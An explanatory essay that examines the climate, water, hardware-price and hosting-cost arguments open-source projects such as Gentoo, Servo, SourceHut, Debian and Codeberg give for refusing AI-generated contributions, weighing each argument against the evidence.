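# The environmental and hardware costs of generative AI as arguments against its use in open-source projects

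## AI coding tools, data centres and how open-source projects make rules

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images modelled on its training data. Many programmers now use it, and open-source projects, which take in code from strangers, have had to decide whether to accept code made with it. Some projects and code-hosting services refuse such code, partly for environmental reasons. The data centres that run generative AI use electricity and water, and the companies that equip them buy memory and storage that everyone else needs too. Other projects permit the tools, and some of their members think the environmental argument is factually wrong or would require something a volunteer project cannot deliver.

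### Who decides what a project accepts

An open-source licence lets anyone use a piece of software, change it and pass it on. An open-source project is the group of people who develop such software together, usually in public. *What does AI mean for Open Source?* (Retter, 2026) describes a range from one person writing for pleasure to teams at large companies whose business depends on the product. Many contributors receive no pay. In survey results from 2021 that Retter quotes, 91% of contributors gave fun as a reason for taking part, 85% altruism and 80% kinship. People with motives like these may well care how the work gets done, not only whether the program runs.

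Someone who wants to change the software submits a patch (a set of edits to the code) through a forge, a service such as GitHub, Codeberg or SourceHut that hosts source code and the tools for working on it. On many forges, this submission is called a "pull request". Servers then build the changed software and run its tests, a process called continuous integration (CI). Finally, one or more maintainers, the people with authority over the official copy, read the patch and accept it, send it back or reject it.

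An open-source licence gives everybody the right to copy and modify the software, including people the developers dislike, but it gives nobody the right to have a change accepted. A contributor who disagrees with the maintainers can publish a separate version, called a fork. Retter did this in 2024, forking the database eXist-db to create Elemental. A project's refusal of AI-generated code therefore applies only to its own copy.

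Maintainers can set conditions on contributions because they supply the time and computing resources that contributions use. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* describe reviewers' attention as scarce and often volunteered, and say contributors are supposed to put in effort of their own in return. They add that traditional practice also assumes a patch has a human author who understands it and can vouch for it. Many projects run their tests and downloads on servers that companies, universities or supporters donate, while a forge has to pay for its own.

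Projects set conditions for people who send patches in their contributor guidelines, while forges set theirs in terms of use, which can exclude whole projects. Rules about AI may sit in the general guidelines, in a separate policy file, or in a file of instructions that coding tools load automatically. These rules are recent. Of the 92 dedicated AI policy files whose history Hora and colleagues traced, 84 dated from 2026. The final decision may rest with a founder, a small team, a foundation or a vote of the members.

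### From a request to a patch

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model that produces text and code, and most open-source AI policies concern LLMs. Training builds the model once from a very large body of text, and each later use of the model is called inference. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding tool, describes the steps of inference. Software first converts the request, or prompt, into tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. The model then computes output tokens from these one at a time, using electricity for each, and software converts them back into text.

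In a chat, a programmer might paste in a faulty function and ask for a correction, which takes one call to the model. The programmer then copies the answer into a file, runs the tests and returns to the chat if they fail.

A coding agent is a program that calls an LLM many times in a row to read, write and test code with little supervision. It automates the work of copying code, running it and returning to the LLM with the results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite to find out which tests fail and why, search the project for the code responsible, open and change the relevant files, and run the suite again to check the repair.

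The agent feeds the result of each step back to the model, and the model's next output determines the next step. Bolin writes that one request could lead to hundreds of steps.

A coding agent's total input depends on both the number of calls and the length of each prompt, which grows as the agent works. In the basic design, each call resends the whole conversation so far, including the original request, every command and every file the agent has opened. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *a* more, *n* calls take in a total of *np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. In a hypothetical task with a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more at each step, 20 calls would take in 230,000 tokens, although the longest prompt would have only 21,000. A single chat answer to the same first prompt would take in 2,000.

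Providers can partly remedy this with prompt caching. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so servers can store the calculations for that part and reuse them. According to Bolin, when caching works, the computing for a conversation grows roughly in proportion to its length rather than to the square of its length. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching does not reduce the token count, even where it lowers the bill. Token counts alone are therefore not enough to determine an agent's electricity use.

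Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran an agent with eight LLMs on 500 real software problems and found that input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. In the most expensive attempts at a given problem, the agent tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly, with no matching gain in success. Two agents can therefore use very different amounts of computing to produce the same patch.

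### From the request to electricity, water and hardware

The agent itself usually runs on the programmer's computer, while its calls to the model travel over the internet to a data centre. (Some programmers run smaller models on their own machines and pay for the electricity at home.) Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, sort the electricity behind an answer into four parts:

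- **AI processors.** These chips, often called accelerators or graphics processors (GPUs), do the model's arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them.
- **The host computer.** Each group of accelerators needs an ordinary processor and DRAM, the working memory found in computers, phones and servers.
- **Idle machines.** Operators keep spare capacity switched on for surges and breakdowns.
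- **Overhead.** This is mainly cooling and the conversion of power from the grid.

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, leave training, the programmer's own device and the public internet out of their estimate of a prompt's environmental impact. Other researchers have counted only the accelerators. Part of the disagreement over a prompt's impact comes from these different choices about what to count.

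Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common cooling design. Air or liquid carries heat from the machines to a circuit of chilled water, and another circuit carries it outdoors, often to a cooling tower. The tower sprays warm water into a stream of outside air. Some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it, and the operator must replace the lost water.

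A dry cooler does the same job by blowing air over sealed pipes. It evaporates no water, but it has historically needed more electricity. Masanet thinks newer AI machines that tolerate warmer coolant may narrow the gap. Masanet also warns that "closed-loop" cooling doesn't mean cooling without water. Filling the pipes takes water, and some closed systems still evaporate water outside the circuit.

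Data centres use water on site and, indirectly, through the power stations that generate their electricity. Nuclear plants and plants that burn fuel often evaporate water for cooling, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water from their surface. The amount of reservoir evaporation attributed to electricity depends on the convention the analyst uses. Masanet gives an American example in which this amount changes about twentyfold, depending on whether the analyst subtracts the evaporation that happened before the dam existed and divides the rest among electricity, irrigation and other uses.

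How much of a data centre's water use is on-site or indirect depends on the building and the local grid. The data centre in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) evaporates no water for cooling, so all the water counted in the study is indirect. The same AI workload could have a very different footprint in another building.

Water figures can also obscure the difference between withdrawal, which is all the water a facility takes from a source, and consumption, which is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balancing Bits and Drops* that a cooling system that passes river water through once and returns it can withdraw a very large volume while consuming almost none. They also stress place and season. A litre of water matters far more in a dry region in a dry month, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same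 damage wherever it comes from. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that most indirect water is not drinking water, so its use does not draw directly on public supplies.

Data-centre hardware has an environmental footprint before it is used. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates this footprint for a graphics card by adding the footprints of the processor (based on the area of its silicon) and the memory (based on its capacity) to a fixed amount for the casing, circuit board, heat sink and transport. The total includes factory energy and the mining and refining of metals such as copper and gold. Cleaner electricity at the data centre does not reduce it. Assigning a share of the total to one request is difficult because the share depends on how long the card stays in service and how much work it does in that time.

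AI data centres compete with ordinary computer buyers for memory and storage. HBM is stacked DRAM, and manufacturers make it in the same factories as the DRAM in laptops and phones. Data centres also buy solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on NAND flash chips. When AI companies' orders for these parts grow faster than factories can increase output, other buyers may face higher prices, including volunteers who need a new laptop and projects that need a new server.

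### Units

A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses electricity, while a watt-hour measures energy, the amount it uses over time. The light-bulb comparisons below follow the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How is Electricity Measured?* (2008) and the U.S. Department of Energy. The household comparisons use the average American home's electricity purchases in 2022, from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, and Masanet's figure for indoor water.

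| Unit | Size | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | One watt for one hour | A 15-watt LED bulb lit for four minutes |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 Wh | A 100-watt bulb lit for ten hours |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1,000 kWh | An average US home's electricity for nearly five weeks |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1,000,000 MWh | The electricity of about 93,000 such homes for a year |
| Millilitre (mL) | A thousandth of a litre | About 20 drops of water |
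| Litre (L) | 1,000 mL | An average US home uses 522 L indoors each day |
| Kilogram of CO₂ equivalent | Greenhouse gases that warm the climate as much as 1 kg of carbon dioxide | Burning a little under half a litre of petrol |

### Other objections, and what the two sides dispute

The environmental argument is rarely the only one made against AI code. For *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) read the AI rules of 67 prominent projects and the discussions behind them, and sorted maintainers' concerns into seven areas, none of which was energy or hardware. The most consistent complaint about code was the time needed to review it. One maintainer said AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". Maintainers also complained about quality, because a neat-looking patch may not work and its sender may be unable to explain it. They worried about copyright too,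 since the legal status of a model's output is unsettled and a project must be able to license everything it ships. Critics of the industry also object to the pay and conditions of the people who label and filter training data, and to the automated crawlers that copy websites for training and add to the load on small projects' servers. Retter does list environmental concerns, alongside social, economic, political, legal and technical ones. A project that refuses AI code may therefore have several reasons, and could keep its rule even if its argument about water were refuted.

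On the environmental argument itself there are two positions. Those in favour of refusing want a project to reject AI-generated work, or a forge to turn away projects that rely on it, because of what the tools cost in energy, water and hardware. Those in favour of permitting would leave the choice of tool to the contributor, usually on conditions such as disclosure or a human who answers for the patch. They part on four questions:

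1. How much energy and water does one piece of AI-assisted work use? The relevant figure is the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more use, as distinct from a share of the industry's total.
2. How much do data centres use altogether, and how much of that is for AI?
3. How far does AI explain the rise in the price of memory and storage?
4. Does one project's refusal reduce any of the harm? This is partly a factual matter, since a contributor whose patch is unwelcome may use the same tool elsewhere. It is also a moral one, since some people hold that a project should keep out of a harmful practice even if its abstention changes very little.

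## The case for refusing on climate and water grounds

Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users typically compile programs on their own machines, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024. Energy was a small part of its reasoning. Projects that followed Gentoo discussed energy and water at greater length. By August 2026, the staff of the code-hosting service SourceHut were calling climate their biggest concern, and a Debian developer had based a proposal mainly on climate, which was put to a vote.

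### Gentoo's three reasons

In *RFC* (2024), a message to Gentoo's developer mailing list on 27 February, Michał Górny proposed banning contributors from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and similar tools for code, documentation, messages, bug reports or ebuilds (the scripts that tell Gentoo how to build a program). The ban would cover only Gentoo's own content. Górny thought Gentoo could do little about the upstream projects whose software it packages.

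Górny gave three reasons:

1. **Copyright.** Companies train LLMs on large amounts of copyrighted material, so a model might produce something Gentoo cannot legally use.
2. **Quality.** LLMs are good at plausible nonsense, and Gentoo can't rely on every contributor to know the risks.
3. **Ethics.** AI companies disregard copyright and people, and the AI boom is an excuse for layoffs, worsens the internet and helps spammers.

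Górny raised energy use under ethics, in one short sentence about the AI bubble "causing huge energy waste". He did not mention water, though Gentoo's wiki page on the policy later did.

Most of the early replies in the thread Górny started were supportive, and hardly any discussed energy. Kenton Groombridge saw a "significant opportunity for Gentoo to set the example". Others were uneasy about the ethical ground. Rich Freeman wanted Gentoo to take no stand on it, arguing that a community that loses a tenth of its members over each moral question will end up very small. Marek Szuba agreed with Górny's ethics but would have left them out of the justification because Gentoo had not condemned the invasion of Ukraine. Sam James supported the ban but worried that it was "slightly performative" because nobody could really enforce it.

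Gentoo's infrastructure lead, Robin Johnson (2024), who disclosed working for a company that rents out AI processors, did respond to the energy argument. Johnson started from Facebook's figure of 2,638 MWh for developing all four sizes of its LLaMA model, and estimated that this equalled the energy 118 average people use in a year. Johnson expected AI to eventually become more efficient than a human at the same work, but thought it was not yet. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people go on heating their homes and eating whether or not a model writes their patch. A model that replaces an afternoon of somebody's programming therefore saves little more than the computer's electricity for that afternoon.

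Gentoo's council approved the ban unanimously on 14 April 2024, as Górny announced in *AI policy approved* (2024). The motion allows the council to revisit the ban if somebody makes the case for a tool that poses no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. A tool would have to meet all three conditions, so one that ran entirely on clean electricity would still fail if its training data were a legal risk.

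### Servo's sentence and its descendants

On 15 May, delan and Robinson (2024) proposed an AI policy for Servo, an open-source browser engine. They wrote that AI tools need "an unreasonable amount of energy and water to build and operate". They also objected to the exploitation of workers who help build the models and to the use of AI to justify layoffs, and described all of this as "harms that we do not want to perpetuate, even if only indirectly". Servo's published contributor guide, *CONTRIBUTING*, includes these objections after paragraphs on the burden on reviewers, correctness and security, and copyright.

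One reviewer of the proposal, gterzian, disputed the ethical paragraph, arguing that contributors could make this choice for themselves, as they do when choosing a computer or a search engine. gterzian suggested asking contributors to consider the ethics and linking to press reports as evidence, since the proposed sentence cited none. Another reviewer, Simon Sapin, wanted the text left as it was.

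According to *Generative AI in Servo* (2025), written later by a coauthor of the policy, Gentoo's policy inspired Servo's, which in turn inspired those of Loupe (the GNOME desktop's image viewer) and Amaranth (a toolkit for designing hardware).

The wording also reached postmarketOS, a Linux distribution for phones. An earlier version of its policy, *Contributing / AI Policy*, repeated the phrase about an unreasonable amount of energy and water almost exactly and added references for both, but it only "strongly" advised against using the tools. According to postmarketOS's *FOSDEM and hackathon* (2026), the developers noticed at a meeting in early February 2026 that the document listed reasons why generative AI was a bad idea but never said that contributors couldn't use it. Oliver Smith's *AI policy*, a change to the document, made the ban explicit and separated the rule from the reasoning.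 The project's *pmOS update 2026 02* (2026) announced the result on 26 February.

postmarketOS's current *AI Policy* forbids contributions made wholly or partly with generative AI, and also forbids recommending the tools to other members for solving problems with postmarketOS. It keeps the older document's sentence on energy and water unchanged but reorders the arguments around it. The ethical objections now come first, followed by the burden on maintainers, whereas the older document began with faulty output and tired reviewers and then introduced ethics with the word "Additionally".

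AerynOS, an alpha-stage Linux distribution, adopted a similar ban. As Borisov reports in *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs*, its maintainers object to the "disproportionate use of electricity and water" in building and running the models, and also cite concerns about training data, quality and copyright. They allow contributors to use an LLM to translate issues and comments into English, and may make exceptions for accessibility. The *Generative AI Policy* of the elementary desktop system also lists "environmental impact" among its ethical concerns, without going into detail.

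The board of Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's computers, argues that generative AI wastes resources. It cites the energy, water, land and hardware needed for training and, "to a lesser extent", inference, as well as the energy, water and minerals used to make the hardware. "These resources are better used on quite literally anything else," the board concludes. This is a claim about opportunity cost, so it does not depend on the absolute size of the footprint.

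The agreement between these projects is very weak evidence about electricity, because several of them took their wording from one another. It is better evidence about what maintainers care about. Whether an amount of energy is "unreasonable" or "disproportionate" depends on what it produces, and the people who wrote these policies thought it produced mostly bad patches. If the patches became good, the same electricity use would be easier to defend.

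The technology team at Creative Commons, the organisation behind the widely used licences, tried to make a moral objection to AI tools that doesn't depend on whether they are useful. *Avoiding generative AI development tools* first argues that the tools bring the team's projects no benefit, citing a finding by the research group METR that developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. That finding concerns tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved enormously since then. The team also says it would be reluctant to use even helpful tools if their makers had harmed others in developing them, if harmful uses paid for them, or if they offered "short-term benefits at an existential cost". This is not strictly a climate argument, since the team doesn't mention energy or water here, but it offers a reason to refuse tools that work, which the climate argument needs.

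### SourceHut's argument

SourceHut's new terms of service bar most AI-assisted work from the forge, even though its staff accept that LLMs are useful. In their August 2026 explanation of the terms, the staff acknowledge that LLMs find real bugs, including security bugs, and that many programmers report good results from writing code with them. They also complain about server load and hardware prices, but describe their rationale as mainly political and ethical, with climate as "the biggest concern".

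Their climate argument has four premises:

1. Emissions have to fall throughout society. Everyone therefore has a duty to reduce the environmental footprint of their own industry, particularly by changing systems and institutions.
2. The expansion of AI is "a massive trend in the wrong direction". It takes clean electricity that other sectors need in order to give up fossil fuels, or else it creates demand for new fossil-fuel plants. SourceHut's staff compare the electricity demand expected from planned AI infrastructure with that of India, where heatwaves made worse by climate change are killing tens of thousands of people.
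3. Institutions can achieve more than private individuals. Shorter showers do little, and wealthy people recommend them partly to spread the blame for their own emissions. An individual who helps to run an institution, however, can make a difference through it.
4. The benefits of AI-assisted coding do not outweigh its costs. Cheap green electricity, fresh water and wildlife are all much more important.

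The conclusion is that people who run software institutions should use them to resist AI-assisted coding, and SourceHut's staff run one.

SourceHut's staff also explain why they act on this issue and not on others. They hold firm views about Palestine, for example, but don't think a rule on their forge would help, and they lack the knowledge to choose a good one. Software development is their own field, so they feel obliged to judge what AI is doing to it. They propose to fight only over moral questions where they have both expertise and some control, which is a fair answer to Freeman's worry in the Gentoo debate that a project cannot fight over every one.

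The first premise is the easiest to accept. If everyone exempted their own industry because it was a small part of the total, emissions would not fall much anywhere. But some uses of energy can grow even as total emissions fall, as when a country uses more electricity for trains and heat pumps. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether AI-assisted coding is worth its emissions, which makes the fourth premise the most important.

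SourceHut's staff weigh the costs of AI as a whole (the demand of a country the size of India) against the benefits of only one use, "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets a model write most of it. A like-for-like comparison would weigh the benefits of AI-assisted coding against its own emissions. The staff do call LLMs an extremely energy-inefficient way to write software, which is relevant to that comparison, but they give no figure. Their rule also covers much more than vibe coding, including a careful programmer who asks a model for one function and checks every line.

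SourceHut's staff compare LLMs to petrol cars, which are also useful, but which most people want to make more efficient and eventually replace with electric ones. The analogy shows that being useful does not exempt a technology from environmental objections. It might also support running efficient models on clean power rather than refusing LLMs, since people who want to replace petrol cars mostly want cleaner cars. Someone defending SourceHut could reply that LLMs already have a clean replacement, because programmers can write the code themselves, as they did until a few years ago.

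### Debian's Proposal H

Debian is a volunteer-run Linux distribution on which many others are based. In August 2026 its developers voted on eight proposals about LLMs. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives their full text. Holger Levsen's Proposal H, which did not win, was titled "Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker".

Levsen's argument is shorter than SourceHut's and makes a stronger claim. Levsen holds that worldwide LLM use speeds up the destruction of the planet's ecosystem, and that no convenience to programmers can make up for a harm of this kind. Levsen also argues that caring about climate change is a natural part of working on Debian, because all of Debian's users live on this planet and protecting it is a matter of life and death for them. Levsen concludes that Debian should encourage its contributors to avoid LLMs where practical.

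Debian's founding document, its Social Contract, names users and free software as the project's priorities. A developer might reasonably say that climate policy is outside both, but Levsen argues that an organisation can't serve its users while ignoring a threat to their lives. This explains why the climate is a proper subject for Debian to discuss, but not why Debian should single out LLMs, since every contribution to climate change threatens the same users.

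Levsen complains in the proposal that people tend to answer the climate objection only by saying that other activities are bad for the climate too, and some of them worse. Levsen doesn't see how this is an argument at all. Levsen says the aim should be to stop the damage as far and as fast as possible, and if other people won't stop, there is more reason to "compensate for their irresponsible actions".

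This is a convincing answer to the crudest version of the reply, because a larger polluter does not make a smaller one harmless. A more careful version concerns priorities. Volunteers have limited time and goodwill, and Debian might reduce emissions more by, say, retiring inefficient servers or cutting flights to meetings than by discouraging LLMs. Saying that everyone should do as much as possible doesn't show that this measure should come first. Levsen could answer that a project loses almost nothing by avoiding LLMs and can still do the other things as well. That answer assumes the loss is small, which a developer who relies on the tools would deny.

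Proposal H's supporters also "condemn LLM (resource) usage but not LLM users", and call on readers to "Fight the game, but not the players." This distinction fits an argument about total harm, in which no single programmer is responsible for much. It is also prudent in a volunteer project where some respected members use the tools. But it may be hard to maintain, because a developer who uses LLMs is likely to take it personally when told that LLM use is destroying the planet.

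Proposal H would not have forbidden anything, despite its strong language. Levsen explains that LLM use is hard or even impossible to detect and that Debian cannot impose a policy on the outside projects it packages, so the text is "just a position statement" that welcomes disclosure. Much of its practical wording is the same as in Proposal F, a cautious statement that also encourages contributors to avoid generative AI where practical. Proposal F does not list the environment among its concerns, so the climate argument is the main thing Proposal H adds.

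### Consequences, complicity and example

The texts above mix three arguments for refusing. These rest on different assumptions, so a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

The argument from consequences is that refusing AI-generated work will reduce electricity and water use. Levsen's call to stop the damage as fast as possible and SourceHut's premise about institutions are both arguments of this kind. The argument holds only if the work a project turns away had a significant footprint and at least some of that work does not happen elsewhere instead. Measurements could disprove either condition.

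The argument from complicity is that a project should not take part in a harmful practice or benefit from it, even if its withdrawal changes nothing. Servo's phrase "even if only indirectly" suggests this argument, as does the Creative Commons team's reluctance to use tools that harmed others. Matthias Geiger makes the argument most clearly in Debian's Proposal A, which would have banned LLM contributions. Geiger calls the resources used in training "staggering" but concedes that individual sessions do not directly use massive resources. Geiger's objection is that nobody could have such a session if AI companies had not behaved unethically. Evidence that one prompt uses very little energy does not answer this objection, because Geiger has already conceded that point.

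It is hard to say where complicity ends, because almost everything a software project uses has a tainted supply chain somewhere. Servo takes its contributions through GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, sells the Copilot tool that Servo's policy names. Gentoo bans AI-generated work from its own contributors but still packages outside software that may contain a lot of it. Ian Jackson's Proposal C in the Debian vote, which was otherwise hostile to LLMs, called a complete ban "currently impractical" for this reason. These compromises are not necessarily hypocritical, since a person can be more responsible for what they make than for what they pass on. But a project that makes them needs to explain how much involvement is too much, and none of these policies does.

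One argument for refusing AI, which Groombridge made in the Gentoo debate, is that a public refusal will influence other people. *Generative AI in Servo* lists a point from the community that a project can only credibly reject AI if it also rejects AI contributions. SourceHut's staff say they will make a small contribution by stating their position clearly and offering a home to people who share it.

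There is some evidence that one project's refusal can lead to others. Servo acknowledges Gentoo's influence, postmarketOS uses Servo's wording, and Geiger lists the policies of Gentoo and the forge Codeberg, along with the GNOME discussion of Loupe, among the sources of Proposal A. SourceHut's staff acted after Codeberg announced its own limits. This evidence does not show whether any refusal leads a data centre to use less electricity, and on that point James's word "performative" remains a fair worry.

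A public position also affects a project's own supporters. After Servo's steering committee voted in early 2025 for two proposals to relax the ban, some people said they would stop donating or contributing. The policy's coauthor concluded that no benefit from the tools was worth the loss of goodwill and called on the committee to reaffirm the ban. This is a practical reason for a project to keep its promise, even if the promise rested on a mistaken estimate of water use.

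### Objections that could lapse

Much of this case is directed at AI as companies build and run it today, and several of its supporters say so. Wouter Verhelst, who voted in the Debian ballot, is the most explicit. In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, Verhelst concludes from experiments that LLMs can make a programmer more productive in some niches, but says they also take vast amounts of data, energy and coolant, which makes them "problematic and to be avoided". Verhelst sees these problems as part of the current state of affairs, and doesn't believe that building or running an LLM inevitably causes them.

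Verhelst therefore wanted a statement that would discourage LLMs now but leave room for a better kind later. Proposal A seemed too permanent because it made no allowance for future tools without today's problems and would have written the ban into the Social Contract, which Debian deliberately makes hard to change. Verhelst found Proposal H closest to this position. In that proposal, Levsen had written that the supporters were not concerned with the technology "as such", which is "just maths" and training material, but with who promotes it, how companies train it, what it does to limited resources, and the economic and political motives behind it. Cleaner electricity would therefore meet only part of Levsen's objection.

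delan took a conditional view of Servo's policy, too, writing in 2024, "If the conditions change, then the policy should change." Until then, delan argued, hypothetical future tools should not weaken a rule about existing ones. Servo's developers make a narrower promise in the policy itself. They say they are open to proposals for tools that mitigate the effects on "project health and maintenance burden", but don't mention energy or water in that sentence. In 2025 the policy's coauthor wanted Servo to exclude tools like Copilot "indefinitely", but was willing to consider exceptions for particular tools with particular purposes. Speech input was the most promising because its makers generally train the model once, it runs on the contributor's own device, and the contributor controls every word. The coauthor was unsure how companies had trained those models.

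That uncertainty brings out a difference between objections based on consequences and those based on complicity. Suppose a company trained a model with electricity from coal and now runs it on solar power that nobody else would have used. For a person who cares only about consequences, one more use might add almost no harm, unless it encourages the company to train another model the same way. A person who objects to complicity could still refuse to benefit from the coal-powered training. That person might accept a new model trained with cleaner electricity, but would not accept the old one merely because it now runs on solar power.

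Some objections to generative AI don't depend on how its electricity is generated. Asahi Linux's board, for example, also holds that LLMs cannot reason and are unsuitable for software engineering.

Even the conditional objections lack a test for when AI use would be acceptable. Gentoo's clause requires anyone who wants an exception to make the case for it, but does not define an ethical concern. During the debate, Johnson asked what good AI output would have to look like and suggested correct attribution, passing tests and no invented dependencies, but no criterion for energy. The policies refer to "unreasonable", "disproportionate" or "unfathomable" amounts, and none specifies an acceptable amount. A contributor running a small model on a solar-powered laptop would therefore have no figure to meet and would have to persuade the maintainers.

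## The case for refusing on hardware prices and hosting costs

If AI companies' orders raise the price of drives, a forge that buys its own pays more even if it doesn't use AI. Codeberg, a non-profit association in Berlin that runs a forge of the same name, made this argument in July 2026, when its members voted to exclude projects consisting mostly of AI-generated code. This complaint is more immediate than the climate objection, which is mostly about harm to others.

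### Codeberg's vote

Codeberg's members discuss proposals at an annual assembly and vote on them afterwards. Codeberg announced in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* that members had passed both of the 2026 proposals about AI. One commits the association never to train generative models on its users' code or data.

The other proposal changed the terms of use and was more controversial. Codeberg reports that about half of its active members took part, with 358 votes in favour, 144 against and 14 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 71% voted in favour. Voting closed on 22 July, according to It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*.

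Under the new clause, users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools such as Claude and OpenAI Codex. Borisov reports in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* that the clause is justified by the unclear copyright status of such projects and the lack of safeguards against harmful code. The argument about costs is in the announcement, not in the clause, and Codeberg also complains there at length that LLMs damage trust and collaboration between programmers. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a Linux news site, presented the ban as an economic necessity, but economics is only part of Codeberg's reasoning.

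### Paying for other people's AI

Codeberg argues that AI companies shift much of the burden of LLMs onto people who don't use them, through higher hardware prices, energy use and environmental damage. Its main evidence on hardware is a type of drive that it bought for €700 "only some years ago" and that now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. The example shows what one small host now has to pay, but Codeberg doesn't name the model or give its capacity. It also attributes the rise to the training and deployment of LLMs without showing how much of it they caused.

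Hardware prices matter to Codeberg because it owns its servers. In a June 2025 letter to members, it explained that renting from a large cloud company would send donations to the firms it wants to offer an alternative to. Ownership protects the association from rising cloud rents, but it has to pay the current price for hardware whenever a drive fails or space runs out. The same letter describes an SSD that kept disappearing from the main server, and a replacement from another manufacturer that disappeared a few days after it was installed.

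Storing a project also takes more hardware than its size suggests. Codeberg estimated in its October 2024 post *More power for you* that all its data would probably fit on one 12-terabyte drive. But one cheap drive could not serve thousands of people at once, so Codeberg uses fast SSDs, keeps several copies of the data and sends backups to another site.

The sums are still modest. In November 2025 Codeberg was running more than 300,000 repositories (which store each project's files and their history) on three servers. Adding one drive of the type it describes to each server would once have cost €2,100 in total and would now cost €11,100. The extra €9,000 comes to a little over €5 for each of the 1,691 paying members that Codeberg counted in its 2026 budget announcement. Codeberg says it might be able to afford the higher prices, but would then have less to spend on improving the service.

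A new forge would find this harder. Codeberg spent about €300 in 2019, so one drive at today's price would have cost twelve times its annual spending. Second-hand equipment can help. Codeberg received two donated servers in 2025, put one into service and moved the memory from the machine it replaced into another server. It also prefers used hardware because reusing machines avoids the emissions from making new ones. But a host that depends on donated hardware can't plan its growth very well.

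Codeberg extends the argument to other small organisations and to ordinary computer users. It says only the largest cloud companies have reliable agreements for buying hardware, while charities, local cooperatives and research projects face rising bills for websites and storage. It says more expensive computers and phones are "turning personal computing back into a luxury" at a time when people need them to take part in society. Someone who can afford only a device with little storage may have to rent storage from a cloud company.

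This is a plausible account of who loses from high prices, but the price of one type of server drive doesn't show that personal computing has become a luxury. To show that, Codeberg would need the prices of ordinary laptops and phones, and some evidence that people are going without them.

A price rise also does a different kind of harm from pollution. When a factory poisons a river, the people who fish there lose something and nobody gains a matching amount. When AI companies bid up the price of drives, Codeberg loses money, but the manufacturers receive it, and high prices encourage them to build more factories. Any popular product that needs memory chips, including the smartphone, has this effect. A price rise therefore doesn't show that AI wastes resources overall. Codeberg's argument works better as one about fairness, since the buyers who lose are often charities and volunteers outbid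 by some of the richest companies in the world.

### Crawlers and projects with one developer

Codeberg describes two other costs, which are easy to confuse with the price of parts because all three come out of the same budget.

Crawlers that collect training data put extra load on Codeberg's servers. Anyone can download a whole project with a single command, and Codeberg is happy for people to do so. The crawlers instead request every page separately, including every filtered view of a bug list and every file at every point in its history, even where the file hasn't changed. Many of these requests trigger resource-intensive database queries, which slow the site down for everyone.

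In its June 2025 letter, Codeberg explained why the crawlers are hard to stop. Blocking a range of internet addresses used to keep them away for days. Then more and more AI companies seemed to route their traffic through home internet connections. Each address might make only about two requests a day, too few for a per-address limit to catch. Codeberg responded by putting the pages that take the most computing power to serve behind Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before loading a page. Most of the crawlers didn't do the calculation. But Anubis slightly increases energy use, and Codeberg says its protective measures have made the site worse for some legitimate users.

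The remaining cost comes from generated projects that Codeberg hosts. Codeberg describes projects that have a single developer and virtually no users but run heavy CI and frequently publish large files for download. Some use at least as much storage and computing as the largest community projects on the site. Codeberg thinks the developers behave as though they had a large team and a community around them, and "spend resources accordingly". It doesn't want to spend donations on what it calls "ghost projects".

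SourceHut, which also runs its own servers, gives a similar description in *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026). It says vibe-coded projects tend to have needlessly complex CI, larger codebases and very frequent changes, which can lead to outages, and that their developers often abandon them afterwards. But neither forge says how many of these projects it hosts, or what share of its storage or CI they use.

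People were also wasting Codeberg's resources before vibe coding. In 2024 the association found that its biggest repositories included encrypted personal backups, and in 2025 it complained about people using its servers to distribute pirated material. In May 2025 Codeberg wrote that storage capacity was not an issue then. A month later it said limits were becoming more urgent because of growing abuse, but it didn't blame AI-generated projects. Those projects may well have become a serious burden since then, but without figures, nobody outside Codeberg can tell whether they are now a bigger burden than the backups.

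### What the rule can reduce

The new rule directly reduces what Codeberg spends on hosting AI-generated projects. When Codeberg refuses one, it no longer has to store several copies of the files or run the tests. The saving may be limited to Codeberg, since the developer may move the project to another host.

The rule has almost no effect on the price of parts. Codeberg buys too few drives to noticeably affect world demand, and a developer who loses a place on the forge can keep using an LLM. But the rule can delay the day when Codeberg has to buy more drives. If a drive costs five times as much, so does the space that an unwanted project takes up on it. This is a good reason for a host to be stricter about waste, but it applies equally to personal backups made without AI.

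The rule also won't keep crawlers away, because they collect human-written code too. Excluding generated projects gives them somewhat fewer pages to crawl, which has some value. Codeberg said in 2024 that if crawlers were going to put load on its systems, it would rather they did so for content it wanted to host. The members' promise not to train models on users' code binds only Codeberg, so others can still collect the code.

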